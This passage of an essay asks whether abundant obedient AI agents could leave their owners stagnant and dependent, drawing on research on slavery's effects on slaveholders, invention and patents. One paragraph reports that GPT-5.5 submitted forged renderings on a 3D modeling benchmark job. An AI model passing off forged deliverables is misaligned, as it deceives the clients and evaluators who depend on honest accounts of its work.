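# Could abundant obedient AI labor make its owners stagnant, deskilled and dependent?

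## The claim that slavery harmed the masters

Writers since antiquity have argued that slavery harmed slaveholders as well as the people they enslaved. Masters, they claimed, had little reason to invent anything, lost control of their own affairs and made poor citizens. Companies now sell the labor of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision. If enslaved labor made slaveholders stagnant and dependent, abundant obedient software might do the same to its owners. That depends on how slavery actually affected masters and which of its features caused those effects.

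The best-known modern version of the argument is in *Democracy in America*, by the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the early 1830s. He compared the two sides of the Ohio River, Kentucky, where slavery was legal, and Ohio, which prohibited it. He described sparse settlement, forest and half-empty fields on the Kentucky side, and abundant harvests, elegant houses and a constant hum of work on the Ohio side. Kentucky was twelve years older, yet the 1830 census counted about 689,000 people there and 938,000 in Ohio.

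Tocqueville argued that white people in Kentucky associated work with slaves, so the energetic either did nothing or crossed the river to a state "where they may work without dishonor." He wrote that the masters had lost interest in gain and put their vigor into field sports, military exercises and duels, and that slavery kept whites from getting rich and "even from desiring to become so." Farther south, he wrote, almost everyone who ran a commercial operation had come from the North and saw opportunities that the locals had missed. Thomas Jefferson had already complained that slavery damaged the manners of masters, but Tocqueville argued on economic grounds that slavery could now "be attacked in the name of the master."

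Migration weakens Tocqueville's comparison of Ohio and Kentucky. He wrote that the states differed only in whether they allowed slavery, but he also reported that ambitious Kentuckians moved to Ohio and that European immigrants went only to the free states. Some of the contrast therefore came from who chose to live where. His observations could not show whether slavery made people idle or industrious people avoided it, and economists who have since compared counties along the border statistically still disagree about the result. He also combined three claims that could be true or false independently: that slaves cost more than hired workers, that whites despised labor, and that masters lost their business skills. Later historians tested the claim about cost most rigorously and found it to be wrong.

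The harm that matters most fell on the enslaved. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery in Human History*, describes slavery as a relation of domination that requires "continuous, naked violence." In the United States, the market in enslaved people also broke up families. The economist Richard Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, estimates that an enslaved teenager in Maryland had about a 12 to 16 percent chance of being sold to a trader during the 1850s. Whether slavery also harmed the owners is a less important question, and the answer doesn't make slavery more or less wrong.

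Slavery's effects on owners should be clearest where slavery was pervasive. The ancient historian Moses Finley distinguished slave societies, whose economies and institutions rest on slavery, from the many societies that merely had some slaves. He counted only five slave societies: ancient Greece and Rome, the colonial Caribbean, Brazil and the American South. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books pointed out that he gave no strict definition. The reviewer readily accepted Rome but thought the case for Athens had to be argued, because nobody knows how much of the farm work there slaves did. *What Is a Slave Society?* (2018) argues for a longer list and perhaps a sliding scale instead of two categories. For AI, the corresponding difference is between a society in which some firms use agents and one that could not run without them, and the worry about owners mostly concerns the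 second.

### Did slavery pay?

The best data come from the antebellum South, the slave states of the US in the decades before the Civil War began in 1861. In the first half of the twentieth century, many historians assumed that slavery there had become unprofitable. They relied on Ulrich Phillips, who argued in 1905 that speculation had driven slave prices so high that the last generation of planters could not recover the cost. As Sutch recounts, the price series was Phillips's only quantitative evidence. The rest of his case was his belief that Black people were incompetent workers. Apologists for the South liked the thesis because it let them claim that slavery would soon have ended without a war.

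In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated the rate of return on buying a slave, as they would for any other investment. They compared the price of the slave and the land with the estimated yearly income from cotton over the slave's remaining life, minus food, clothing, medical care and overseers' wages. For women they added the market value of the children, which Phillips had ignored. Buying a man returned 4.5 to 6.5 percent a year on typical land and more than 10 percent on the best Mississippi soil, while buying a woman returned 7 to 8 percent. Other investments of the time paid 6 to 8 percent or less. Critics reworked the figures for years, and Sutch now puts the average return for the South at between 6 and 8 percent.

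That result refutes the idea that planters were keeping up a financially ruinous custom. It is weaker evidence about whether slavery was a good way to produce things, because slave prices rose and fell with the earnings owners expected. If cotton had become less profitable, slave prices would have dropped until buying slaves was profitable again.

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that Southern farms in 1859 were 35 percent more efficient than Northern ones, and that slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than free farms in the South. They credited the skill of planters and overseers along with the quality of the enslaved workers, directly contradicting Tocqueville's picture of the idle master. But their efficiency index was weak evidence of skill, because it measured revenue and 1859 was an extraordinary year for cotton. When the economic historian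 Gavin Wright compared farms with the same mix of crops, the advantage of slave farms vanished. The evidence that slavery was profitable survived the dispute. Sutch, who wrote a history of the dispute, was one of the book's leading critics and so not a neutral source, but Fogel himself eventually conceded that the calculations did not establish superior management by planters.

### How owners could prosper while the region lagged

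Income per head in the South, counting the enslaved in the population, grew by 1.45 percent a year between 1840 and 1860, against 1.30 percent in the North. Engerman used these figures to argue that slavery had not held the South back. But each of the South's three regions grew more slowly than the South as a whole, at 1.21, 1.28 and 0.82 percent. Migration explains the difference. If two districts have equal populations and incomes per head of 50 and 100, the average is 75. If everyone moves to the richer district, the average rises to 100, though neither district has improved. Planters were moving west to better soil and taking or sending enslaved people there, and Sutch attributes much of the South's growth to this. Over the longer period from 1800 to 1860, the South Atlantic states grew at 0.9 percent a year and New England at 1.94 percent.

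The economists Fred Bateman and Thomas Weiss found that Southern factories earned two to three times the rate of return of Southern farms, yet only 6 percent of planters invested in them. They blamed the investors, who kept reinvesting their earnings in cotton and slaves. On that reading, Tocqueville was right that the masters were bad at business.

Roger Ransom and Sutch argued instead that the planters were acting sensibly. In their account, people save until they have enough wealth for old age and bad years. A planter who wants $20,000 in wealth can hold it as a mill or as slaves. If he holds it as slaves, he has no further reason to save, and the district has no mill. By 1860 the value of slaves came to nearly 60 percent of all the capital invested in Southern agriculture. Emancipation wiped out that wealth but left the workers and their skills in place, and the theory predicts that former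 owners would then save heavily. National investment in physical capital did rise after the war, from under 15 percent of output to well over 20 percent, though the war also changed taxes, tariffs and banking.

The two readings matter for AI because they differ on whether the harm lay in owners' judgment or in the regional economy. Bateman and Weiss associate slavery with bad judgment among owners. In Ransom and Sutch's account, owners judged well for themselves, but the region ended up with fewer machines and towns, and better character among owners would not have changed that. The second account is stronger because it explains the lack of factories without assuming that thousands of otherwise profit-minded planters were fools.

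Wright adds that slaveholders could move their wealth. In an article for Behavioral Scientist, *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, he argues that Northern landowners pushed for canals and railroads because these raised the value of their land, while planters had less reason to, since the people they enslaved kept their price wherever they were taken. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, lists few immigrants, poor transport and a mostly uneducated population among the consequences. The usual view among economists is now that the owners gained from slavery while most other Southerners did not.

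Two groups of dissenters think this view is too gloomy about slavery's effect on growth. The first group, historians of the New History of Capitalism, a movement that formed in the 2010s around books by Sven Beckert, Walter Johnson and Edward Baptist, arg​ues that slave-grown cotton was central to American industrialization. Beckert and Seth Rockman called slavery "indispensable to the economic development of the United States." Cotton's share of the economy counts against this. Cotton made up more than half of American exports on the eve of the Civil War, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2014) notes that exports were only about 9 percent of national output and the whole cotton crop about 6 percent. Wright doubts that the South even grew more cotton than free family farmers would have grown on the same land.

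The other dissent is newer and harder to dismiss. If slavery had depressed the South, land there should have gained value after abolition. Francis (2025), in *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?*, followed some 2,200 counties through the censuses from 1850 to 1900 and found that by 1870 farm values per acre in the former slave counties had fallen by about half relative to the free ones. The gap then narrowed, but the counties where slavery had been densest were still behind in 1900. He concludes that slavery promoted growth by supplying cheap labor in places where free Americans preferred not to settle. The finding is good evidence that landowners had been profiting from forced labor, but poor evidence that the population as a whole was better off under slavery, because the price of land rises when its owner can make other people work it for less than they would freely accept.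 Francis and his opponents disagree less about what slavery did for owners' wealth than his title suggests.

### AI labor at the end of 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful measure of how much paid work AI agents can take over. It consists of 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass.

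In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the newest version at 41.3 percent, about twice the score of any other model in its table. Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent faulty work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project.

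A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that agents can do 41.3 percent of jobs, because the index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. Jobs also include much that nobody writes into a brief. The research group Epoch AI tried agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Agents can therefore do real work cheaply and are improving very fast, but they still need people to work with them.

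AI labor is also not certain to be obedient. An obedient agent carries out instructions without bargaining or refusing, and present agents mostly behave that way. But 新智元 reports that in the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handed in forged renderings for a 3D modeling job, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could discover the forgery. Much of the comparison with slavery depends on developers solving this problem, which they may not do.

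Ownership is less simple than it was on a plantation. For this comparison, an owner is whoever commands the labor and keeps its product. Most firms that use the strongest agents rent them rather than own them. They pay Anthropic $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. The developer keeps the model and sets the terms, so the agent obeys the firm only within the developer's limits. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model. The public gets the version with strict safeguards, and approved organizations can apply for the other. When a customer's request touches on biology or cybersecurity, a weaker model often answers it.

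Renters can also lose the labor suddenly. Anthropic temporarily suspended all access to Fable 5, which *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes to government directives. Because of the suspension, the people running the Remote Labor Index had to publish Fable 5's score on only 218 of the 240 projects. A firm can protect itself by running a downloadable model, but it then has to maintain the model.

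Athenian slaveholders hired slaves out to contractors in the silver mines, and slaveholders in the American South hired them out to factories, railroads and neighboring farms, often for a year at a time. An owner who hired out a slave went without that person's work, whereas an AI developer can rent the same model to a million customers at once and keep using it. AI can therefore make labor available to far more people than slaveholding did, while a handful of companies control it rather than many thousands of masters, each with a limited number of slaves.

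### The transfer test

An analogy between slaves and AI agents proves nothing by itself, since the two differ in almost every respect. It is useful only when someone names the feature of slavery that caused a particular effect on owners and asks whether AI labor has that feature. This transfer test requires some evidence that the effect happened, and anyone applying it to AI must specify whether the owner is the developer, the firm that rents agents, or the public.

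Wright, in *Slavery and American Economic Development*, distinguishes slavery as a way of organizing work from slavery as a set of property rights. Those rights let an owner move slaves anywhere the law allowed slavery, assign them to any task, punish them, accumulate them as wealth, and sell or bequeath them. Ransom and Sutch attribute the missing factories to the right to accumulate people as wealth. A firm that rents AI agents doesn't accumulate them as wealth, so it doesn't have this reason to neglect other investment. People who hold shares in an AI developer might have it.

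Tocqueville observed that a hired worker costs money only when there is something to do, whereas a master has to support a slave through "profitless infancy" and old age. He inferred that slave labor was more expensive, but the profit studies contradict him. Still, upkeep was a real burden, and it changed what planters did. Cotton needs many workers at planting and picking and few in between. Because planters had to feed their slaves all year, they kept them busy growing corn, although Southern land yielded 12.5 bushels an acre compared with the West's 32.4, according to Sutch.

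The cause is that the owner pays for the worker even when there is no work. This doesn't apply to a firm renting Fable 5.2, which owes nothing for tokens when it sends no requests. But the developer has already paid to train the model, and its chips cost money while idle, so it shares the planter's motive to find them work, even of low value. It pays to train the model only once, however many copies it runs, whereas a slaveholder bore the cost of raising every child.

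## Cheap labor and the incentive to invent

Cheap labor gives an owner less reason to look for ways to do without workers. If slaves do a job cheaply, a machine that does the same job is worth less, so fewer people buy it and inventors have less incentive to design it. This is the usual economic argument that slave societies stagnated, and historians have applied it to Greece and Rome as well as to the American South.

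The argument rests on induced innovation, the idea that inventors work hardest at saving whatever input has become expensive. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind." Thirty years later, the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that Americans mechanized faster than the British in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarcer and more expensive. Robert Allen has since explained the Industrial Revolution similarly. The new eighteenth-century cotton-spinning machines spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where they saved their owners less money.

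### When scarcity encourages invention

Suppose a machine costs 100 a year and replaces two workers. At a wage of 60, the workers cost 120, so an employer who buys the machine saves 20. At a wage of 40, they cost 80, so an employer who buys it loses 20. Low wages also discourage improvements to the machine. An engineer who cuts its cost from 100 to 90 saves every high-wage employer another 10 a year, but low-wage employers still won't buy it, so the engineer earns nothing from them.

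For a slaveholder deciding whether to buy a machine, the relevant wage is what he could earn by hiring out his slaves, not what he spends on their food and clothing. If he spends 20 a year on each of two slaves, and a neighbor would pay him 60 a year for the labor of each, a machine that takes over their work lets him hire them out for 120 a year. The machine is worth buying if it costs him less than that per year. So slavery discourages machines only where slaves are cheap to hire, however little their owners spend on them.

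*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that whether scarce labor encourages invention depends on the kind of technology. Scarcity raises the savings from replacing a worker, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new tool. A tool that raises each worker's output by 10 a year is worth 1,000 a year to an employer with 100 workers but only 500 to one who can find 50, so scarcity reduces the incentive to invent it.

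Acemoglu calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if improving it lowers the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it raises that marginal product. Labor scarcity encourages the first kind of invention and discourages the second. Let F(L, θ) be output with L workers and technology θ, and let C(θ) be the cost of developing the technology. An inventor who collects the gains keeps improving θ until the benefit of a further step, ∂F/∂θ, equals its cost, ∂C/∂θ. Losing workers raises that benefit only if ∂²F/∂L∂θ is negative, meaning that each additional worker reduces the benefit of improving the technology.

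Most standard models of economic growth rest on assumptions under which scarce labor slows progress rather than speeding it up. Acemoglu thinks the machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may well have been strongly labor saving, but that today's technology may no longer be.

He also proves that in a fully competitive economy, where each firm chooses and pays for its own technology, a small change in technology caused by labor scarcity doesn't raise output net of what the technology costs, because firms have already picked the best technology for the wages they face. Scarcity can make a society richer through invention only if something else is holding invention back, for example if other firms can learn from an innovation without paying for it, or if an inventor with a monopoly supplies too little. The employer who refuses the machine at a wage of 40 therefore isn't making a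 mistake. Any harm from cheap labor comes from missing the discoveries that he and others would have made by using the machine.

### Banks and farm patents before the Civil War

The South patented less than the North. Phillips (2010), in *The Democratization of Invention in the American South*, reports 5.5 patents a year per million Southerners in the 1840s, against a national average of 27.5, and 15.5 against 91.5 in the 1850s. But Phillips attributes the gap to small markets, since poor transport and a lack of cities left Southern inventors with few customers. Between 1846 and 1855, residents of Charleston took out about 40 patents a year per million people and other South Carolinians fewer than 3, although slavery was legal in both places. The regional totals therefore can't show whether cheap labor discouraged invention.

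Mao and Wang (2018), in *Labor Scarcity, Finance, and Innovation*, used changes in banking law as a more direct test. In the early nineteenth century, opening a bank required a charter from the state legislature, and existing banks lobbied to keep competitors out. Between 1837 and 1860, eighteen states passed free banking laws, which let anyone who had the required capital and met a fixed set of rules open a bank. Because the states acted in different years, Mao and Wang could compare the change in patents after a state passed its law with the change over the same years in states without one. New banks made inventions easier to finance. If cheap labor discouraged labor-saving machines, the extra credit should have produced fewer of them where there were many slaves.

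On average, a state with a free banking law produced 11.6 more patents in the third year than a state without one. Manufacturing patents increased in both free and slave states, but farm patents fell slightly in the slave states.

Later drafts changed the numbers a little. Mao and Wang (2021), in *Access to Finance and Technological Innovation*, put the increase at 12.13 patents, or 48 percent of the average of about 25 a year. They estimated that farm patents rose by 87 percent after the law where enslaved people had made up 4.4 percent of the population early in the century. Farm patents rose by 28 percent where the share was 21.5 percent, and fell by 3.4 percent where it was 30.4 percent.

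Mao and Wang explain the fall with a version of Acemoglu's model. Labor and technology together contribute θ + (1 − θ)L^β to production, where L is the amount of labor, θ is the level of labor-saving technology, and L and β are between 0 and 1. Inventing costs θ²/2γ, where a higher γ means better access to finance. Setting the benefit of a further improvement equal to its cost gives θ = γ(1 − L^β). If β and γ are both 0.5 and L is 0.25, θ is 0.25. Doubling γ raises θ to 0.5 if L stays the same. But if planters use the new credit to buy slaves and L rises to 0.81, θ drops to 0.1. Southern banks did lend for this purpose and accepted enslaved people as collateral.

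This holds only if slave labor was cheap to hire, and apparently it was. In another draft, *Access to Finance and Technological Innovation*, Mao and Wang (2018) estimate that a Northern farmhand earned about three times the daily rate for hiring a slave in the South. The comparison is rough because wages and hire rates did not always cover the same food and lodging, but the gap is large.

The fall in farm patents is the weakest part of the study. An average state produced 1.83 farm patents a year, so a 3.4 percent fall is one fewer patent every sixteen years. In a separate comparison among states where slavery was relatively common, farm patents fell 29 percent while other patents rose 37.5 percent. But only five Southern states passed free banking laws, and few free banks opened in three of them (Alabama, Florida and Georgia), so much of the evidence about slave states comes from Tennessee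 and Louisiana. It is safer to conclude that new banks set off a boom in farm inventions in the North but not in the South than that they reduced Southern invention.

Mao and Wang also checked their result using the cholera epidemic of 1849 to 1854, which killed thousands of enslaved people. In the counties where it killed the largest share of them, new banks led to more farm patents than elsewhere. In a second check, new banks had a smaller effect on patenting in states that received more Irish immigrants, who were legally free but so poor that they took almost any work. The published article, *Access to Finance and Technological Innovation* (2022), keeps both checks. The Irish result suggests that cheap labor discourages invention even when nobody owns the workers, which is important for any comparison with AI.

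### The planters' own inventions

Patents did not protect new varieties of seed, so they are a poor record of what planters invented. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) draws on the account books of 142 plantations, which contain more than 700,000 daily records of the cotton picked by some 6,200 enslaved people. Between 1801 and 1862, the average amount picked per person per day rose about fourfold, or 2.3 percent a year, considerably faster than labor productivity grew in the American economy as a whole.

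Olmstead and Rhode credit most of the increase to better cotton plants. In 1806 Walter Burling of Mississippi brought back seed from Mexico City. At first it did badly in the Mississippi Valley, but by 1820 Southern breeders had crossed it with local varieties. The bolls of the new plants ripened closer together and the cotton hung out of them, so a person could pick far more in a day. After ginning, which separates the fiber from the seeds, about a third of the picked weight was usable fiber, compared with a quarter for older varieties.

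Some planters were systematic breeders. Henry Vick of Vicksburg made enslaved workers pick the finest bolls from the most productive plants. He ginned this cotton separately and planted the seed in isolated fields so that other varieties couldn't pollinate it. In 1843 he found a single promising plant on someone else's plantation and bred from it a variety that he sold across the region. The British tried to get similar results in their colonies and failed.

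Edward Baptist, a historian associated with the New History of Capitalism, disputes that seed explains the rise in picking and attributes much of it to planters who set individual quotas and whipped people who missed them. Both explanations could be true, since an owner with better plants could also force people to pick more. Moving to better land also raised cotton output. Olmstead and Rhode (2010) found in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* that by 1840 a worker in the newer cotton regions produced twice as much as one in the old South. But the plantation records and the seed trade make it hard to argue that slaveholders had no interest in better methods.

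Planters were interested in methods that made slaves more productive. In Acemoglu's terms, the new seed was labor complementary because it raised the value of each additional picker, so a planter who owned a hundred slaves gained more from it than a farmer who worked alone. Between 1800 and 1860 the real price of cotton fell by 0.5 percent a year, yet from 1804 on the price of an enslaved man of working age rose by 1.9 percent a year. The cotton gin also increased the demand for labor. It saved labor in removing seeds, but it made cotton so profitable that planters wanted many more people to grow and pick it. Abundant labor seems to have changed what Southerners invented, but it is less clear that it made them invent less.

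The South also had few factories. In *Manufacturing Where Agriculture Predominates*, Sokoloff and Tchakerian (1997) attribute this to cotton rather than to slavery as such. They sorted rural counties in the South and the Midwest by their main farm product and compared manufacturing output per person in 1860. Wheat counties produced $13.78 in the South and $9.12 in the Midwest, while corn counties produced $6.23 and $7.31. Counties that specialized in meat and butter produced about the same in both regions. The South fell behind because of its cotton counties, which produced only $4.52. Sokoloff and Tchakerian conclude that cotton was so profitable that people there had little reason to make anything else.

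But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cotton from the effect of slavery very well. By the 1850s slave plantations grew roughly 95 percent of American cotton, so the counties with the fewest factories also depended heavily on slaves. Tobacco was a slave crop too, yet manufacturing output in tobacco counties was $10.15 per person, more than twice that of the cotton counties. Slavery evidently didn't rule out manufacturing, and having an extremely profitable use for slaves did more to discourage it than slavery itself.

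### Patents after emancipation

*The shadow of slavery on industrial innovation* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) finds that Southern counties where slavery had been more common in 1860 fell behind in manufacturing patents, but only after Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South that ended in 1877. In a 2022 draft of the article, Jung and Yoon report that the effect disappears if the data stop in 1880. If slavery had made Southerners uninventive, the effect should have been visible as soon as slavery ended.

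Their explanation is that employers regained control of their workers. During Reconstruction, a federal agency supervised labor contracts, and Black men could vote. Afterward, Southern states enforced vagrancy laws, which made unemployment a crime, and anti-enticement laws, which banned employers from offering better terms to someone already under contract. Officials applied the anti-enticement laws more intensively where slavery had been common. Manufacturers there could hire Black workers cheaply and had less reason to develop machines. Patents declined in low-skill industries, which could make the most use of such workers, but Jung and Yoon found no significant change in high-skill ones. Literacy also became less of an advantage in getting a skilled factory job.

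This undermines the idea that masters acquired a lasting habit of neglecting invention. The gap opened more than a decade after 1865, when workers again became cheap and unable to leave. A habit formed under slavery should have been strongest in 1865 and weakened as the former owners died. The study can't show how much slavery reduced manufacturing patents before the war, because it measures changes from the prewar level. But it suggests that invention depended on the labor employers could get at the time.

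Farm patents are harder to explain. Their relationship to earlier slavery stayed about the same throughout, and Jung and Yoon reason that the new laws returned farming to its earlier conditions. But if forced labor had been suppressing farm inventions, emancipation should have encouraged them, at least until 1877, and the data show no sign of this. Reconstruction may have been too short and violent for a fair test, but the result still fits poorly with Mao and Wang's account, which is specifically about farm patents.

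### When the workers left

A sudden loss of labor is a better test, because it changes the price of labor without anyone having planned to mechanize. In 1927 the lower Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the refugee camps. They made Black refugees work on the levees, and people who tried to leave risked a beating. Many still left for Chicago and other Northern cities.

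Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with unflooded counties in the same state that had looked similar before 1927, and followed both groups until 1970. The Black population of the flooded counties dropped at once and did not recover. Over the following decades, landowners there ran larger farms and used more machinery than those in the comparison counties. Unflooded counties along other large Southern rivers showed little sign of either change, so being near a large river doesn't explain the result.

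The landowners were mostly adopting machines that already existed. Manufacturers had been selling tractors well before the 1930s, and replacing mules with tractors reduced the labor needed for planting and cultivating by about 30 percent. Southern planters hardly used them, partly because labor was cheap and partly because of how they hired it. No machine could yet pick cotton well, so planters needed many workers at harvest and kept them on annual contracts. A planter who had already committed to workers for the year saved little by using a tractor in the spring.

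Mechanizing did not make land in the flooded counties more valuable, as it should have if planters had been ignoring a better way to farm. Planters also tried hard to bring the workers back, and one of them, LeRoy Percy, called the loss of labor the most serious problem they faced after the flood. Both facts suggest that cheap labor had served the owners well, even though it delayed the modernization of their region.

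The Bracero program brought Mexican farmworkers to the United States on temporary contracts until Congress let it expire in 1964. California's tomato growers, who had depended on these workers, switched almost entirely to mechanical harvesters in about five years. Researchers at the University of California had already developed the harvester and a tomato firm enough to survive it. As in Mississippi, growers adopted a machine because they had lost workers, but its inventors had started while labor was still plentiful.

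### Computing cost as the wage of an AI agent

Slavery discouraged the use of machines because it let employers get more labor at a low price. Vagrancy laws also kept labor cheap after the Civil War, and poverty had much the same effect on Irish immigrants. Obedience contributed because workers who can't leave or bargain can't push their wages up.

An obedient AI agent doesn't bargain either, but the cost of the computing it uses is something like a wage. A firm that rents agents pays by the token, while the developer pays mainly for chips and electricity. This cost isn't always low. Fable 5's spending limit on the Remote Labor Index was three-quarters of what a freelancer had charged for the median project, and a firm that paid that much would have almost as much reason to save agent labor as human labor.

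If computing becomes much cheaper, the incentive to save it may still grow, provided use rises by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose an industry spends $1 million a year on computing for AI agents. If the price falls tenfold and use rises twentyfold, the bill doubles to $2 million, and a method that needs 10% less computing saves $200,000 a year instead of $100,000. If use rises only fivefold, the bill falls to $500,000 and the method saves $50,000.

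The low-wage employer in the earlier example had no such incentive, however many workers he employed, because he would have needed another machine for every two of them. A developer, by contrast, pays to design better software once and can then use it in every copy of the model. If the method in the example costs $150,000 to develop, it pays for itself within a year when the industry's bill is $2 million, but not when the bill is $1 million. Cotton seed was similar. A breeder with one good plant could multiply it cheaply, and the variety was worth more when more people were picking cotton. Like the cotton breeders, the developers of AI agents have a strong incentive to get more out of the labor they control.

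Firms that rent agents have less reason to save AI labor. At the prices Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, a task in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12. If a firm runs the task a hundred times a year, cutting its cost by a tenth would save $120, less than a day's pay for an engineer. Anthropic might run millions of such tasks for its customers, so it gains a great deal from producing each token more cheaply. It's less clear that it gains from helping customers use fewer tokens, since it charges for each one. Small customers could therefore keep wasting tokens even while developers quickly become more efficient at producing them. Like the planter with annual contracts, a developer also has little reason to save labor at quiet times, when its chips would otherwise be idle.

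Mao and Wang suggest that large planters might also have disliked labor-saving machines because a machine that replaced slaves would have lowered the price of slaves, who were most of the planters' wealth. A firm that rents agents has no such asset to protect, but a company that owns data centers does. It benefits from software that gets more valuable work out of its chips, as planters benefited from better seed, but it would lose money if someone found a way to do the same work without those chips. Unlike the planters, though, it has rivals that sell the same kind of labor and might use such a method.

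The closest parallel to the missing machines is improvements that have to be made separately in each workplace. Suppose a company has two incompatible databases, and its clerks copy 10,000 records a year from one to the other at $5 a record, or $50,000 a year. Merging the databases for $20,000 would pay for itself in about five months. If an agent can copy a record for 5 cents, the annual cost falls to $500 and the merger would take 40 years to pay for itself, so a sensible manager would leave the databases alone. The same reasoning applies to forms that collect the same information twice and to reports that nobody reads.

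But agents might also do the merging, and if they reduce its cost from $20,000 to $200, it again pays for itself in about five months. So such improvements are at risk only if agents cut the cost of routine work much faster than the cost of redesign. There is no obvious reason to expect that for software. Often, though, the main difficulty is getting people to agree. Two departments may each want to keep their own database, and a legislature has to vote before an agency can drop a form that the law requires. Cheap agents don't remove those obstacles, and by doing the tedious work they remove much of the pressure to overcome them. A company might merge its databases only when its agents become expensive or unavailable, just as the planters in the flooded counties turned to tractors only when they had lost their workers.

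## Who does the inventing when the workers obey

Even when an improvement would pay for itself, someone has to think of it and someone has to have the authority to carry it out. In a slave society these were often different people. A Roman slave who ground grain by hand knew better than his owner how slow the work was, but only the owner could afford a water mill, and he might never have ground any grain. *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy* (Wilson 2002) cites a price list issued by the emperor Diocletian in 301, which puts the stones for a hand mill at 250 denarii and the stones for a water mill at 2,000, not counting the rest of the mill.

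This problem could arise even where labor was expensive. People tend to improve a job when they understand it, can change it and stand to gain from improving it. Under slavery, the people who understood the work had no authority to change it and no claim on the gains, and those with authority often thought the work beneath them.

### The case for Roman stagnation

The German classicist Hermann Diels made a version of this argument in 1914, in lectures on ancient technology, to explain why the Greeks and Romans never came near an industrial revolution. Flohr (2016) reports in *Innovation and Society in the Roman World* that Diels gave two main reasons: aristocrats thought little of technical achievement, and slavery gave people little incentive to look for alternatives to manual labor.

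Moses Finley gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He granted that ancient technology made some progress but thought it never raised output per worker by much. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015), he wrote that ancient states with growing populations either sent people away or brought in plunder and tribute, which he took as proof that they could not produce much more at home. He blamed cheap slave labor and a landowning class that did not try to maximize its returns. He also quoted a Louisville merchant who had told Tocqueville that slavery "deprives us of the energy and spirit of enterprise" found in the free states. Finley warned that Greek and Roman slavery worked differently from American slavery, but he called this particular comparison "valid and necessary."

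The political theorist Jon Elster, reviewing Finley's books in the London Review of Books, took Finley's explanation to be mainly psychological, in that the wealthy had skill and capital available but did not care to use them on production. Elster also pointed out a contradiction in another of Finley's essays, which asked what scope there was for technical growth before machines could run on anything but muscle, and in the next sentence mentioned the water mill, which does not run on muscle.

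In *The End of the Past*, the Italian historian Aldo Schiavone combined the economic and psychological explanations. *Why Rome Declined and Modern Europe Grew*, by the economist Mark Koyama, describes the result as an equilibrium with two supports. First, slaves did what machines might have done, so there was less reason to develop machines. Aristotle had already called the slave a living tool and remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Second, educated people regarded the work that slaves did as dirty and degrading. Roman engineers built superb bridges, roads and aqueducts, but according to Schiavone, neither they nor their clients understood that machines would have been most useful on farms and in workshops, where slaves did much of the work.

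In Schiavone's account, economic growth made this worse. Between about 200 BC and AD 150, trade and manufacturing expanded by using more slaves, which further lowered the standing of craft work. Merchants who had made a fortune bought land, because landowning carried the most prestige. Cicero thought trade deserved the highest respect when the trader had made enough money and retired to a country estate. So the people who knew most about business kept leaving it. Koyama finds Schiavone's account powerful but says historians can't yet assess it decisively.

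George Mason, a Virginia planter who owned many slaves, applied the argument about contempt to ordinary people. He told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that "the poor despise labor when performed by slaves" and that slavery discouraged arts and manufactures. Benjamin Franklin had similarly complained that slaveholders' children grew up "disgusted with labour" and unable to earn a living.

Mason's claim is hard to accept for the South as a whole. About three-quarters of white Southern families owned no slaves in 1860, and most farmed with their own hands. They may have despised taking orders in another man's field or kitchen, where their neighbors would have compared them to slaves. That would have kept them out of plantation gangs and perhaps factories, but it would not have stopped them from improving their own farms.

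### The mills that Roman writers ignored

In 1935 the French historian Marc Bloch argued that the Romans knew about the water mill but made little use of it, and that it became common only in the Middle Ages, after slaves had become scarce. If he had been right about the dates, the water mill would be the best single piece of evidence that slavery held machines back.

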